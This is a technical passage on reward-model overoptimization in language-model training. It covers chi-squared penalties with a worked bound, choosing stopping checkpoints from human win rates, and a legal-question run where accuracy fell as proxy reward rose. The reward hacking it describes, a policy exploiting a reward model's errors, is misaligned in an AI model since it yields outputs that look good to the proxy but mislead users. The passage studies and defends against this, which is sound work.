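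New rounds of labels also have limits when the original data are narrow. The experiment drew its instructions from the same pool each time, so the labels covered new responses but no new subjects. If an AI judge supplies the labels, new rounds correct the reward model's errors in learning the judge's preferences, but they repeat the judge's own consistent mistakes.

Some researchers have tried to update the reward model without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The paper's method feeds the policy's internal representations to the reward model during training, because these look different when a policy is overoptimizing. The paper illustrates this difference with only eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones. The method may detect that a policy is repeating a pattern,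 but without new labels it can't show whether people like that pattern.

### Penalizing a different divergence

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had little more effect than stopping training early. Even under a KL limit, a policy can concentrate on a few responses that the reward model badly overrates. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a chi-squared penalty instead. It proves that optimizing a proxy under this penalty can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward if the two rewards are correlated under the starting policy.

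The reason is easiest to see for single responses. Let r be that correlation, and let g be the gain in average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. Let C again be the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's responses, so that C − 1 measures the chi-squared distance. Reaching a proxy gain of g uses up g² of this distance. The remaining C − 1 − g² consists of changes that don't affect the average proxy score, and in the worst case all of them lower the true reward. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is therefore at least

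r × g − √((1 − r²)(C − 1 − g²)).

With r = 0.6 and g = 1, a policy with C = 2.25 gains at least 0.2. A policy with the same proxy gain and C = 3 could lose 0.2. The second policy has changed more than its proxy gain required, and a chi-squared penalty discourages that.

The guarantee's condition quickly becomes harder to meet as optimization increases. If scores are normally distributed, the guarantee holds for best-of-4 when r is above 0.42, but for best-of-16 only when r is above 0.76. If the errors are also normal, those correlations correspond to pair accuracies of about 64% and 77%. Reinforcement learning often moves the policy much further from its starting point. C is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so a policy 20 nats from its starting point has a C of at least 485 million, and no realistic proxy gain would satisfy the condition.

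With narrow preference data, r can also vary by subject. If it were 0.6 on software but 0.3 on medicine, the policy with C = 2.25 would still be safe on software but could lose about 0.18 on medicine. A developer needs human judgments on medical responses to find that out.

*Correlated Proxies* also deals with agents that act over many steps. Similar choices at each step can still lead to very different situations, so the method penalizes changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action. A separate network estimates the size of these changes. In several simulated environments known for reward hacking, chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the chosen coefficient than KL penalties and often led to a higher true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, penalizing these changes is the same as penalizing changes in its choices, so any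 benefit has to come from the chi-squared form.

### Choosing a stopping point

All these remedies leave some errors in the reward model, so developers still have to decide when to stop optimizing against it. Since the proxy score usually keeps rising after quality has peaked, they need people to check the outputs periodically.

Suppose a developer saves the policy at regular intervals and has people compare each saved version's responses with the starting policy's. Each check uses 400 new prompts on subjects the preference data covered and 200 on a subject it didn't cover. That last subject makes up a fifth of real use, so the last column weights the two win rates by 80% and 20%.

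| Checkpoint | Gain in proxy score | Win rate, familiar subjects | Win rate, new subject | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 58% | 55% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 63% | 57% | 61.8% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 66% | 52% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 67% | 43% | 62.2% |

At checkpoint 4, the proxy score and the win rate on familiar subjects are both still rising. On the new subject, however, the win rate is 43%, which means people now prefer the starting policy. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so 43% is two standard errors below an even split. That is enough reason to pause training and repeat the comparison on more prompts from that subject.

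If the second comparison confirms the drop, the developer has to choose an earlier checkpoint. Checkpoint 3 has the highest weighted win rate, but its lead over checkpoint 2 is only 1.4 points and each weighted figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the data don't show which of the two is better. Checkpoint 2 is the safer choice because it has had less optimization and shows no sign of decline on the new subject.

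The chosen checkpoint's win rate should then be measured again on fresh prompts, since the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. If four checkpoints all had a true win rate of 60% and each was tested on 400 comparisons, the highest measured rate would average about 62.5%.

The four checks take 2,400 comparisons, which would cost at least $2,400 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label. Detecting smaller changes costs much more. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 2,500. Human checks also have the same weaknesses as human approval, so they work best when raters have the time and tools to verify facts.

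The timing of the checks also matters. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal questions in which quality fell almost from the start. The first three checkpoints came within the first tenth of the run, and the researchers automatically measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions.

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
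| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The first drop is only five questions and could be chance, but by step 45 the policy answered 14 fewer questions correctly than at step 15. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01, too low to trigger a typical limit on divergence. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained policy got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and corrected only four of the original's errors. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.
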